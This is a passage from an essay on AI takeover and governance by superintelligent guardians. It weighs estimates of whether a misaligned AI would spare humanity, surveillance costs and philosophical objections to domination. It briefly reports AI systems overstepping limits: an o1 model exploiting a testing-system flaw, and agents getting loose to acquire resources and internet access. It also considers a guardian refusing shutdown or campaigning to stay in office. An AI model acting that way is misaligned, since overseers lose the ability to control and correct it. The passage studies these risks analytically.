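An AI might also want very little. Yudkowsky replies that companies would not be satisfied with such an AI. If one escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another. Training on hard problems also rewards persistence. He cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system and used it to start the program and get the answer. More recently, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI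 got loose in the summer of 2026 and worked together to obtain resources and internet access. None of these systems tried to take over a planet, but their behavior makes it hard to expect that AIs will be easygoing by default.

### Whether humans could pay

If the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't give you $77, he might still buy something from you for that amount. Many people think humans could likewise always trade with a superintelligence because of David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

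In Yudkowsky's example, two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 10 hours to make 15 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia then works 25 hours and Sylvania 45, so both save time even though Freedonia makes both goods faster.

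Trade saves Freedonia one hour, but a selfish Freedonia would seize Sylvania's fields and farm them itself if that saved two. Ricardo's law compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both countries will go on existing. Horses could still pull loads after the car arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of their hay, and most of them went to slaughter. To keep their sunlight, humans would have to offer the AI more than it could make with that sunlight itself, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

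Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a capable enough AI would take its trading partners apart and use their atoms to build better ones.

Humans would have more bargaining power early on. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) argues that forecasters of extinction assume the smarter side always wins, as in chess, and forget how long it takes to move the materials for a machine civilisation around the globe. If this is right, an AI would need human miners, drivers and electricians for years, and people could ask for promises in exchange for their work. But those promises would protect people only if the AI kept them after it had enough robots to replace human workers.

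### How little caring would be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts that a completely indifferent AI would kill people, but thinks complete indifference is unlikely. In a reply to Soares's post, he guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of that difference comes from delay, because industrialising as fast as possible would wreck the climate, and keeping Earth habitable might slow the AI down by about a month. Leaving a gap for sunlight accounts for little of it.

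A delay matters to a patient AI because the universe is expanding, which moves distant galaxies permanently out of reach. By one rough estimate, a two-year delay would lose about 200 galaxies, or four parts in ten billion of the total. That is a huge loss in absolute terms, but proportionally it is close to the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

Christiano thinks that even a tiny concern for humans would outweigh a loss this small. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on the feelings of fictional characters, and on honouring gods that hardly anyone believes in. He argues that training produces messy preferences, and that an AI could easily come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent,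 mostly because AIs might fight one another or find killing useful while they were still weak.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would very likely delay an AI's expansion by less than a year and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He gives an 85 per cent chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The motive might fail if the AI were impatient, were racing other AIs or never got round to acting on it. That leaves a chance of about 70 per cent that a small motive exists and is enough. After adding the other ways people could die, he expects a takeover to kill about half of them and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. He stresses that any survivors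 would still have lost control of the future.

Greenblatt's critics doubt that an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. One gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that cared about humans in this way would always find a better use for the resources that leaving Earth to them would take up. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to make small sacrifices to avoid trampling on somebody who is already there. Most people would not kill the inhabitants of a planet to gain a galaxy, even if they could do more good with the galaxy. This seems right about people, but it is much less clear that training would give an AI this kind of caring rather than the first.

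Yudkowsky and Soares think that a small amount of the right kind of caring is almost as hard to produce as a large amount. In a follow-up interview with the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky compared producing a small amount to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 for only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require writing all of Windows 11.

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suppose that an AI did spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and ask how it might interpret those words. It might grant every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might govern people for ever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. It might let humanity develop but keep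 pushing it in directions that suited the AI's other preferences. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes. They add that even people who love nature would probably edit out the parasites that eat their hosts alive, and that an AI fond of humans would probably want to edit humans too.

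Most of these examples are bad frameworks, but in several of them people survive for a very long time. The supplement therefore gives more reason to doubt human self-rule under such an AI than to doubt human survival. An AI would need quite a specific motive to keep people alive without interfering with them.

Respect for the boundaries of other beings could be such a motive. One reader of Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human writing may well pick up this respect, which would lead them to leave existing people alone without making them want to look after anyone. Dalrymple wanted a guardian to protect similar boundaries. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares the AIs' position to that of humans who discover a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. People would probably not want to let it die out if saving it took almost no resources, but they would not hand over the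 planet either.

Soares doubts that humans would leave the octopuses alone. He thinks people who met young aliens would want to teach them the meaning of friendship. The boarding schools for Native American children lend his view some support. Christiano can reply that many people now regret those schools, and that human kindness towards weaker beings, though imperfect, includes some care for what those beings want.

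Competition might also remove an AI's slight concern for humans. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* includes the argument that if AIs build new AIs for many generations before any of them is secure, those that spend nothing on humans will tend to win, and such concern will be the first motive to disappear. A single AI that won early would face much less of this pressure, which is a problem for proposals that rely on several guardians to check one another.

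In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin replied to Greenblatt that outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are very unlikely, because people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back. Either they would beat the AI early, or it would remove the threat completely. He expects about 89 per cent of people to die if an AI takes over, whereas Greenblatt expects 50 per cent. He also doubts that a rogue AI would measure its losses in galaxies, since today's models tend to misbehave in confused and erratic ways. He thinks the only people likely to survive are those who pose so little trouble that the AI can tolerate them, and he groups a remnant kept in "zoo-like conditions" with extinction.

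### Aliens and unseen observers

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive because someone else valued them. Greenblatt suggests that it might meet aliens who would trade for living humans. In a later discussion he put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to keep people alive at about 35 per cent, and thought it rather more likely that trade would give it a reason to do so.

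An AI might be rewarded for sparing humans even by people it never meets. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) considers a future in which humans build an aligned superintelligence and settle a large part of the universe. They could then simulate AIs that had taken over and reward those that spared their humans. A real AI that had taken over could not be sure that it was not simulated itself, so it would have a reason to spare its humans too.

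This argument is stronger than it sounds because the AI would give up so little sunlight. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is in such a simulation. By leaving the gap, it gives up 4.5 parts in ten billion of what it has. Dividing that by one in a million gives one part in 2,200, so the AI gains on average if the reward is worth more than that share of its wealth. A motive this weak would not persuade anyone to make a large sacrifice.

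But the AI would have to guess what its observers wanted. Some might reward it for sparing humans, and others for using the Sun efficiently or preserving a different species. If the possible rewards roughly cancel out, the AI has no reason to favour humans. Soares has also argued that an AI could see through attempts to influence it with simulations. Observers who did want humans might be content with a record of them. Scanning people's brains and storing the data would take far fewer resources than keeping a living planet, which Greenblatt estimates would use perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has, and the AI could still sell the data later. Soares considers most outcomes of this kind effectively death. For an AI to give people self-rule for the sake of its observers, it would have to believe that the observers cared how humans lived as well as whether they existed.

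### The price of leaving people unsupervised

Christiano and Greenblatt mainly estimate the cost of keeping people alive. Letting people run their own affairs adds the risk that, having just built one superintelligence, they could build another. Soares thinks this risk gives an AI a reason to kill them, since that would be easier than preventing it by watching everybody closely.

Suppose an AI leaves people entirely alone, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that they will eventually build a rival that takes everything from it. Its expected loss from that risk is a millionth of everything it has, about 2,200 times the 4.5 parts in ten billion it gives up by leaving them Earth's sunlight. Scaled to Arnault's $170 billion fortune, the sunlight is worth $77 and the expected loss from the risk is $170,000.

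The one-in-a-million chance is an assumption, and it is probably too low, because these people have already built one superintelligence. At one in a hundred, the risk would cost $1.7 billion. If the rival took only a thousandth of what the AI had, a one-in-a-million risk would still cost $170, more than twice the price of the sunlight. The risk would cost the same as the sunlight only if the chance of losing everything were one in 2.2 billion.

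Carl Shulman, who has written widely about advanced AI, replied to Soares that supervising humans would also take only a trivial part of an AI civilisation's resources. Such a civilisation would already have robots and secure computers everywhere, and it could assign several superintelligent police to each human. Christiano likewise thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could almost eliminate the danger from humans with much less than a trillionth of its resources.

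A rough calculation supports them. If the AI used 100 kilowatts to watch each person, a thousand times what a human body uses, watching eight billion people would take 800 terawatts, about half of one per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The table compares the resources required.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | In Arnault's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 2 parts in a quadrillion | 0.04 cents |
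| Watching each person with 100 kilowatts | 2 parts in a trillion | 36 cents |
| All of Earth's sunlight | 4.5 parts in ten billion | $77 |
| A one-in-a-million risk of losing everything | 1 part in a million | $170,000 |

If the watchers cut the risk to one in a trillion, the remaining risk costs 17 cents, and supervised life on a sunlit Earth costs about $78, compared with about $170,000 for unsupervised life. An AI with just enough concern to give people their sunlight would therefore almost certainly watch them. So would an AI fond enough of people to pay the $170,000, because it could save nearly all of it by spending 36 cents. It would leave them unwatched only if it valued their privacy or independence in its own right. The abundance argument holds that an AI would go away and ignore people, but its logic implies that the AI would leave a guard.

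This guard could still allow much self-rule. The AI would lose nothing if the hypothetical town elected a foolish council, changed its taxes or let its bars stay open all night. It would only need to ban rival superintelligences, which is also a duty of Neyman's watchman. Shulman and Christiano are therefore probably right that an AI that wanted people to live could let them govern most of their own lives at little loss to itself.

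But an AI that supervised people only for its own safety would not protect them from one another. A plague released from a laboratory would not threaten it, nor would a war between countries, as long as neither side was building a superintelligence. It would watch the town's computers closely but might ignore its vaccine laboratory. Proposed guardians are meant to protect people from these dangers too. This would take little extra effort, since the monitoring would already be in place, but the AI would have to want to protect people.

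The ban on rivals could also grow. Shulman's police would put controls in all computers and robots, and might also need to regulate research. Another participant in the discussion worried that, over very long periods, a self-taught genius might work out in his head how to build an AI and run it somewhere the police had missed. People might also enhance their own minds. An AI that expected to last billions of years would have a reason to restrict education or genetics long before anybody posed a danger.

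Human governments leave most people alone partly because surveillance is expensive. A police force that needs twenty officers to follow one suspect around the clock has to choose its suspects carefully. A superintelligence could watch everyone all the time using a share of its resources equivalent to 36 cents out of $170 billion, so only its own preferences would limit how closely it watched.

Keeping the sacrifice small also depends on people staying within their allotment. If a settlement started with all of Earth's sunlight and doubled its energy use every century, it would need the Sun's entire output after 31 doublings, or about 3,100 years. An AI willing to give up $77 might not be willing to give up $170 billion, so it would limit growth at some point. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* makes the same point, that people could flourish at little loss to the AI only within the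 resources it had allotted them. People could run everything inside the limit, but an AI that gave up resources out of slight concern would have little reason to let them change it.

People might also ask for the power to dismiss the guardian. If there were a 1 per cent chance that they would switch the AI off for good, and it lost everything as a result, granting that power would cost it $1.7 billion on the same scale, about 22 million times the price of the sunlight. An AI that valued human life at a few hundred dollars would refuse. The abundance argument can explain why an AI might give people a wide zone of self-rule at almost no cost to itself, but not why it would let them control the framework.

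### Whether to dismantle the Sun

People could also disagree with an aligned superintelligence about how much to leave alone. A Dyson shell only collects sunlight, but some writers expect that a superintelligence would eventually take the Sun apart for matter to build computers. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years. One writer argued in 2025 that this would probably happen within 10,000 years, whether AIs competed or cooperated. Sceptics doubted the timing, since removing all of the Sun's matter against its gravity would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 20 million years.

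The argument then turned to whether a human-controlled civilisation should take the Sun apart. One participant argued that no democracy would, because most people want to go on living on Earth under the real Sun. He doubted that 51 per cent would ever vote to dismantle it within a few years. A patient civilisation could start with another star, or with a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and let people on Earth decide about the rest in their own time.

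Others answered that waiting would be a terrible waste, because galaxies would move out of reach in the meantime. They thought engineers could light Earth with an artificial sun that looked and felt the same, using less than a billionth of the real Sun's output. One compared the objectors to residents who block new housing, and thought it good that uninformed majorities often cannot stop such projects. Another participant suggested a compromise in which engineers would remove two-thirds of the Sun's mass, leaving a small red star that could burn for trillions of years, and set up mirrors to keep Earth warm.

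An aligned AI could not settle this dispute simply by doing what humanity wants, because the answer depends on whose wishes it counts and how. Whoever chooses the method therefore decides the dispute before anyone votes. If the AI counted the votes of people alive now, it would probably leave the Sun alone. If it gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live, it might conclude that the galaxies matter far more than the objections of eight billion people. Under Yudkowsky's plan to follow people's extrapolated wishes, it could dismantle the Sun over people's protests if it predicted that they would change their minds if they knew more.

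People under a perfect artificial sun would lose almost nothing by the standard of non-interference, and most might never notice the change. But they would depend on the AI for daylight, and nobody today has the power to turn daylight off.

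## Whether any design gives humans power over the framework

An AI that spared Earth could let people decide nearly everything for themselves and still give them no say over the limits. Most of the other cases share this combination to some degree. The table compares all eight cases on the four questions from the opening section.

| Case | What the guardian decides | What remains for humans | Who can change the line | What holds the guardian to it |
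|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's Sysop | Whether an act harms somebody without consent, anywhere in human space | What people do with their own share of matter | The AI, if its view of what is best changes | Its goodwill |
| Neyman's night watchman | War, mass killing, rival superintelligences and a few related matters | Everything else, mostly through national governments | The major powers, by consensus | Training that rival governments have checked |
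| Alexander's archipelago | War and pollution between colonies, the right to leave, a class for every child | Each colony's laws, and which colony to live in | Alexander does not say | Alexander does not say, though the colonies pay for its army |
| Puerto Rico's oversight board | The budget, and any law that the board thinks would defeat the act's purposes | Other laws and the daily running of the island | Congress | Federal courts, and financial targets that end its mandate |
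| A bounded AI authority with a human override | One kind of work that a constitution names | Everything else | Human institutions, which can suspend or dissolve it | Its acceptance of correction, which nobody can yet guarantee |
| Native American tribes | Whatever Congress chooses to take up | Tribal government, courts, police and schools | Congress, by an ordinary vote | Courts, elections, lobbying and publicity |
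| Princely states and League mandates | Defence and foreign affairs in the princely states, nearly everything in most mandates | Internal affairs for the princes, little for the people of most mandates | The Viceroy in India; the League and later the United Nations for the mandates | Cost, publicity and pressure from other countries |
| An AI that spares Earth | Rival AIs, and how much energy people may use | Whatever does not threaten it | The AI | A slight concern for people, and the tiny cost of sparing them |

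In every case except the mandates, people keep most of the decisions they face in an ordinary week. The cases differ much more in who can change which decisions people keep. Nobody under the Sysop could do so, and neither could the neighbours of an AI that merely spared them. Puerto Ricans have to wait for a legislature in which they have no vote to make such changes, as Samoans did. Native Americans vote for Congress, but they are a small minority of its electorate. Neyman gives the power to the governments of major countries, so a citizen of a small country would have no share in it. Rost gives it to human institutions but doubts that they could use it.

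The last column shows how the human guardians differ from the artificial ones. Outside pressure sometimes restrained Congress, Britain and New Zealand, but in most of the AI designs the main restraint is the character the makers gave the guardian. Neyman's treaty adds inspection, but most of it happens before the watchman takes power.

### Pets of kind owners

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) argues that humanity would be unfree under a superintelligent AI, however good its character. He begins with a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 about life after computers took control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." His argument applies even to an AI that always cared about humanity, which is what most people who worry about that future are trying to work out how to build.

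He takes his definition of domination from Pettit's 1997 book. On that definition, a power to interfere is domination only if the interference would be arbitrary. Interference is arbitrary if the agent can do it or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected as they themselves judge them. A democracy that taxes its citizens interferes with them, but not arbitrarily, because they can hold it accountable.

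Sparrow takes his next premise from his opponents, the writers on friendly AI. They generally assume that a superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit it, which is why they care so much about its motives. If they are right, the only thing that would stop a friendly AI from eating us, as Sparrow puts it, is that it doesn't want to. It could therefore interfere in any choice anyone makes.

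A supporter of friendly AI can reply that the AI's interference would never be arbitrary, because it would always serve our interests. Sparrow answers that a dictator who interferes only for his subjects' good is still a dictator. Under the definition, interference is non-arbitrary only if something *forces* the powerful to respect other people's interests, and a kind ruler respects them without being forced to.

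On his account, power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to arguments and justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and citizens must be able to stop it when they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then carried out their decisions would meet the first condition but not the second, because nobody could stop it if it no longer listened.

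Sparrow finally appeals to Pettit's "eyeball test", under which people are free if they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. An AI would probably have cameras everywhere but no eyes to look into. Sparrow argues that people would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats do to the owners who feed them, and would find it hard to make plans while wondering how it would react.

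Pettit's current version of the theory is less demanding than this suggests. People need adequate but not complete security in their basic liberties, equal to everyone else's. These liberties are the choices that matter for flourishing in their society, such as speaking, associating, moving house and making contracts. If social pressure is plainly enough to stop a rich neighbour from abusing his wealth, his poorer neighbours can still look him in the eye. A guardian that could act only against weapons and rival AIs would hardly touch these liberties. But most of the proposed guardians could interfere in every part of life, and social pressure would not stop them.

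Sparrow concludes that anyone who really expects superintelligence should reconsider whether to build it. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he argues that they would be giving up their freedom and should regard the prospect as a threat rather than a promise.

### Whether to hope that God does not exist

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, thinks the argument proves too much. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, restates it as three premises:

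1. Freedom is worth wanting.
2. Anyone who wants freedom should want to have no dominator.
3. Anyone who wants to have no dominator should hope that a friendly superintelligence never exists.

Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose goodness follows from its knowledge and freedom. Like the friendly AI, God means well. God might consult people before acting, but they could never overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. Even a God who never intervened would have the power to do so. Anyone who accepts the three premises should therefore hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many people, including some who don't believe in God, to refuse to hope for that, which means they must reject one of the premises.

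Luck suggests revising the first premise. He imagines a friendly superintelligence that helps people to transform themselves, after which they slowly become decadent. To protect their luxury, they decide to destroy or dominate every alien civilisation that might one day threaten it. They succeed if the AI can never act against human interests, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the future in which it stops them is clearly better. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something remains able to interfere when that is right. He compares this to parenting and cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but that removing their power altogether would deprive the children of care and intimacy.

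A defender of Sparrow can accept the conclusion about God. The journalist Christopher Hitchens accepted it, comparing God's rule to a dictatorship that people could not escape even by dying. A less drastic answer is that people will decide whether to build a superintelligence but cannot decide whether God exists. Sparrow's practical advice is to reconsider a research programme, so it applies to superintelligence and not to God.

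The defender can also question the example of the aliens. On Pettit's account, people must be able to exercise their basic liberties without preventing others from exercising theirs. If the aliens count as persons, exterminating them was never among humanity's basic liberties, so an AI that prevents it takes none away. The threat to freedom is the AI's uncontrolled power to prevent anything else it likes. A court that included aliens could protect them without such a power, if it could enforce its rulings. The comparison with parents is limited in a similar way, because parents answer to courts and their children grow up. Luck says he is not claiming that adults are like children, and he is right to avoid that claim, given how the League of Nations used it.

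Luck and Sparrow disagree less than they seem to. Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and Sparrow accepts that people might sometimes do well to accept this. Luck is also not confident that an AI would be the right kind of dominator. Luck's argument is a good reason not to treat the powerlessness objection as decisive, because a guardian may prevent something worse. But people under his ideal guardian would still be as powerless as Sparrow says.

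### Domination or inferiority

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, thinks republicans misunderstand their own objection to having a master. In *The Pecking Order*, which introduces his book of the same name, Kolodny (2024) argues that much political feeling that looks like a love of freedom is really a fear of inequality between persons. On this view, a slave's deepest complaint is that somebody ranks above him. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two worries, one about invasion and one about social hierarchy.

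He also objects that non-domination is impossible to achieve. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, attributes this to the combination of two features of how domination is defined. Any kind of will can dominate you, whether it belongs to a person, a company or a state, and the mere ability to interfere is enough. But any crowd of strangers could band together and attack you. If this ability counts as domination, everybody is dominated all the time, and no institution can help.

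Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. An existing agent may be able to interfere with you, or such an agent may come into being later. Only the first is domination. The second is a risk, to worry about according to how likely it is. On this distinction, a superintelligent guardian dominates the people under it because it already exists and could interfere tomorrow, while a world that might one day build a guardian is only at risk of domination.

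Kolodny holds that only natural persons can stand above or below one another, because it makes little sense to rank a person against a collective body. On his view, when the state seems to stand above you, your real complaint is against the officials who make its decisions. Applied to an AI, this would mean that the Sysop makes nobody inferior, provided that no human controls it. Neyman's watchman would be more worrying, because a few governments can change its duties and everybody else must live with what they choose. Pettit's theory would instead make the Sysop more worrying, because it answers to nobody, while the watchman answers to at least some people.

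The theories also disagree about an AI that leaves for space. Icardi discusses a standard example of a gentle giant who could overpower a village but has no wish to, and who exiles himself to a nearby hill. Republicans generally think he dominates the villagers, because he can come back whenever he likes. Kolodny thinks the villagers have no superior, because the giant does not exercise his power over them. An AI that went to the asteroids and ignored humanity would be in the giant's position. It would no longer be in that position if it posted a guard.

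Kolodny's verdict on machines is hard to accept in full. He excludes collectives because comparing a person with a committee makes little sense, but comparing a person with a superintelligence does make sense, and Bostrom defines superintelligence by such a comparison. People would talk to the guardian, defer to it and try to stay on good terms with it. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, asks whether Kolodny has adequately explained why hierarchy is objectionable in itself. Without that explanation, it is hard to say why a machine at the top should matter less than a human at the top.

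Kolodny's approach does raise the useful question of whether some people control the guardian. A design may free everyone from the AI's discretion but leave them subject to the engineers or governments that control it.

### Consent at the founding

A designer might try to escape the objection in six main ways. Each might remove people's powerlessness, reduce it, or support an argument that it does them no wrong. Reducing it is worth something because philosophers generally agree that domination comes in degrees, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

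The simplest design is to ask people first. Suppose the whole world votes on a guardian before anyone switches it on, and 80 per cent say yes. In Pettit's example, Bob can refuse Andrea a drink without dominating her because he holds the keys to the alcohol cupboard on her terms. If humanity gave the guardian power on humanity's terms, the guardian might likewise be able to refuse people things without dominating them.

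But Andrea can get her keys back by giving a day's notice. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) uses the same example and adds that Bob would dominate her if he made her wait because he was concerned for her health, rather than because she had told him to. Her consent protects her only because she still controls the arrangement. Pettit likewise allows a people to limit the state through a founding vote, or to uphold the limit later by leaving it in place. This counts as upholding it only if they could take steps to lift it.

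A founding vote also lacks the consent of the one person in five who voted no and of everyone born afterwards. Pressure could undermine the consent of those who voted yes. If the alternative to a guardian were an uncontrolled race between AIs, voting yes would resemble the Menominee's vote for termination, cast under the threat that their own money would be withheld. Patients do give valid consent to surgery when the alternative is death, but the surgeon did not cause the illness. If the companies racing to build superintelligence also offered the guardian as the cure, they would be much less innocent than the surgeon.

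A vote therefore gives people power over the framework only on the day they cast it. Afterwards it gives them no further power, though it supports the argument that the guardian does not wrong those who freely chose it. That argument weakens as voters change their minds, or die and are replaced by others.

### An amendment power that the guardian honours

A standing power to change the rules avoids most of these gaps. In the best case, the guardian publishes the procedure and obeys every valid vote. The residents of the hypothetical town could then campaign to repeal the rule that closed their vaccine laboratory. If they lost, they would have had as fair a hearing as citizens get in a good democracy.

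Whether humans have power over the framework depends on why the guardian obeys them. If a master let his slaves vote on his rules and always accepted the result, he would be a far better master than most, but they would still be voting only with his permission. Rost similarly argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that overrides are worth little if people lack the practical capacity to use them.

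Citizens of an ordinary state can also act outside the procedure when it fails. In 1787 the American founders replaced their first constitution without the unanimous agreement of the states that it required. Pettit writes that a people might come to have this kind of power outside any constitution. Under a guardian that could stop every uprising, people could rely only on the procedure it recognised.

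Simpson raises a different problem, about the citizens who would hold the power. To control a state, he argues, they must be able to act together against it, but then they can also act together against any one of them. They can escape domination by the state only by being able to dominate one another, so nobody can be free in Pettit's sense. Gregory distinguishes the two problems as state domination and majority domination.

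Pettit answers that voters are not the kind of group that could do this. When something new happens, a local council can deliberate and decide what to do. A team of lifeguards has ready-made plans for a few emergencies and follows whichever one fits. Voters resemble the lifeguards, because a constitution gives them ready-made ways of electing a legislature and challenging its decisions, but no way of jointly picking on a neighbour. Similarly, drivers can together follow the rules of the road without having any plan for attacking cyclists together.

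This suggests limiting the amendment power so that a world assembly could only strike out rules or retire the guardian, and could not direct it against anyone. If the assembly could order the guardian to do anything, 60 per cent of humanity could have it ban the religion of the other 40 per cent.

Strong countries could still attack weak ones if the assembly struck out the rule against invasion. Kolodny makes this objection about ordinary states, arguing that a people who wanted to harm somebody would only need to stop restraining the government. Pettit replies that citizens who have a plan for checking the state need not have a plan to stop checking it. His reply fails for this design because a vote to strike out a rule would be such a plan. Drafters could require the consent of the countries most at risk, but that would bring back the vetoes that make Neyman's treaty so hard to change.

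The power to amend the rules makes people less powerless, perhaps much less, if the voters are the people who live under those rules and the guardian reliably obeys their votes. They are still partly powerless as long as the guardian could refuse.

### A guardian that cannot overstep

A master who will not give orders differs from one who cannot. According to Simpson, Pettit does not accept moral conviction as a sufficient check, since people change their minds and give in to temptation. An external obstacle is sufficient, and so is an inner one that disables a person as a phobia does. For example, a landlord with a paralysing fear of heights does not threaten the privacy of a tenant whose loft he could reach only by ladder.

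A guardian that could not even want to exceed its rules might be like the landlord. Sparrow partly agrees, because he thinks human freedom could survive only if a friendly AI *could not* act against humanity's interests. But he doubts that a machine with hardwired desires would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. Luck has a good answer to the doubt about agency, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and are still agents.

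The more serious doubt is whether the limits would hold. Phobias can be treated, and a guardian that keeps rewriting itself to stay ahead of its rivals, as Neyman's would, could treat its own. Sparrow also fears that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests would drift away from what we actually want. If it mistook vaccine laboratories for weapons factories, it would close them permanently.

Limits of this kind would prevent the guardian from going beyond its rules, which is most of what Sparrow fears. But they would give nobody power over the rules themselves. Their defenders can answer that part of the objection only by arguing that a few fixed, published prohibitions do people no wrong.

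They would do more in combination with an amendment power. Designers could leave all the rules open to change and make the guardian incapable only of refusing a valid vote. People would then control the framework without relying on anybody's goodwill. This combination comes closest to removing the powerlessness. The guardian would still have to judge which votes were valid, and it might try to win the votes it could not refuse. A superintelligence that wanted to stay in office would be very good at campaigning, so its makers would have to make campaigning impossible for it too.

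### Several guardians that check one another

Republican thinkers have long wanted to divide power. Pettit thinks the rule of law probably requires dividing it, at the very least by making courts independent of the rest of the government. Having several guardians could divide power in a similar way, since a town that lost its case before one could appeal to another.

Simpson's main example applies directly to this design. Three masters live near a slave. None is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two are. If one is hostile and the other two refuse to help, the slave is at the mercy of those two. Simpson argues that the slave would be unfree even if all three were kind, because he would still benefit from keeping their favor, and only their own choice would keep them from joining forces against him.

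Pettit would say that three masters who merely might combine don't yet dominate anyone. He contrasts them with the customers in a café full of hostile racists. If each customer knows that the others would help him throw a newcomer out, the group dominates the newcomer before anyone speaks. Whether several guardians dominate people would then depend on how ready they are to act together. Human conspirators need time and trust, and one of them may betray the rest. Superintelligences that could inspect one another's code and strike a bargain in a second would be much more like the café's customers.

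Yudkowsky scorns the whole approach. In a 2009 comment quoted in the survey *Elites and AI*, he answered "None" when asked what political system could make squabbling AIs safer than a single AI built correctly, and compared the question to asking how to move your legs to outrun a jet plane. His answer assumes that somebody can build the single AI correctly. It is also only about safety, and a balance among guardians might be worth having for the sake of freedom even if it were somewhat more dangerous.

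There might also never be several guardians of similar strength. In his 2015 essay *Should AI Be Open*, Scott Alexander expected gradual progress to produce many roughly equal AIs. But if the first AI to reach human level quickly pulled far ahead, it would have no equals to check it.

Rival guardians would give people some power only if the guardians needed something from them. American presidents, courts and Congress compete for public support, which lets small groups use one branch against another. Designers could imitate this by letting a human assembly decide whenever two guardians disagreed. Each guardian would then have a reason to seek the assembly's support, at least until the two found it easier to agree with each other.

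### Humans who grow into the guardian's equals

People might escape domination by becoming as capable as their guardian. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, the philosopher Callum Zavos MacRae argues that domination is possible only where power is unequal. If it were possible without unequal power, he says, it would make no sense to describe it as a denial of equal status or as an inability to look others in the eye. If he is right, people who caught up with the guardian would no longer be under its domination, whatever its rules were. A guardian that helped them catch up would also be a good answer to the playground objection, since children leave playgrounds when they grow up.

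How long people take to catch up with the guardian depends on how much faster they improve. Suppose, unrealistically, that a single number could measure ability, and that people start with a thousandth of the guardian's. If they improve by 10 per cent a year and it improves by 5 per cent, they catch up in just under 150 years. If both improve by 10 per cent, they never do. The guardian can choose its own rate and could probably limit theirs, so it would control when it retired.

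Making people as powerful as the guardian would also create the conflict that a guardian is supposed to prevent. Thomas Hobbes argued that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting or by joining with others, and he thought this made life without a sovereign intolerable. The guardian could not keep the peace among ten billion people who were each as powerful as it was. If only a few thousand people caught up, they would become everybody else's new masters, and because they would be natural persons, they would be superiors in Kolodny's sense as well as Pettit's.

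The safest version would let humanity as a whole become the guardian's equal, through institutions and trusted AIs, without giving any one person that much power. People would eventually stop being powerless. Until then they would be as powerless as under any other guardian, except that they could look forward to a date when this would end, if someone other than the guardian had set the pace of the change.

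### A mechanism and not an agent

If domination requires an agent, a framework that contains no agent would not dominate anyone. Gordon Worley, a critic of Yudkowsky, wanted a Sysop of this kind, run on unconscious rules.

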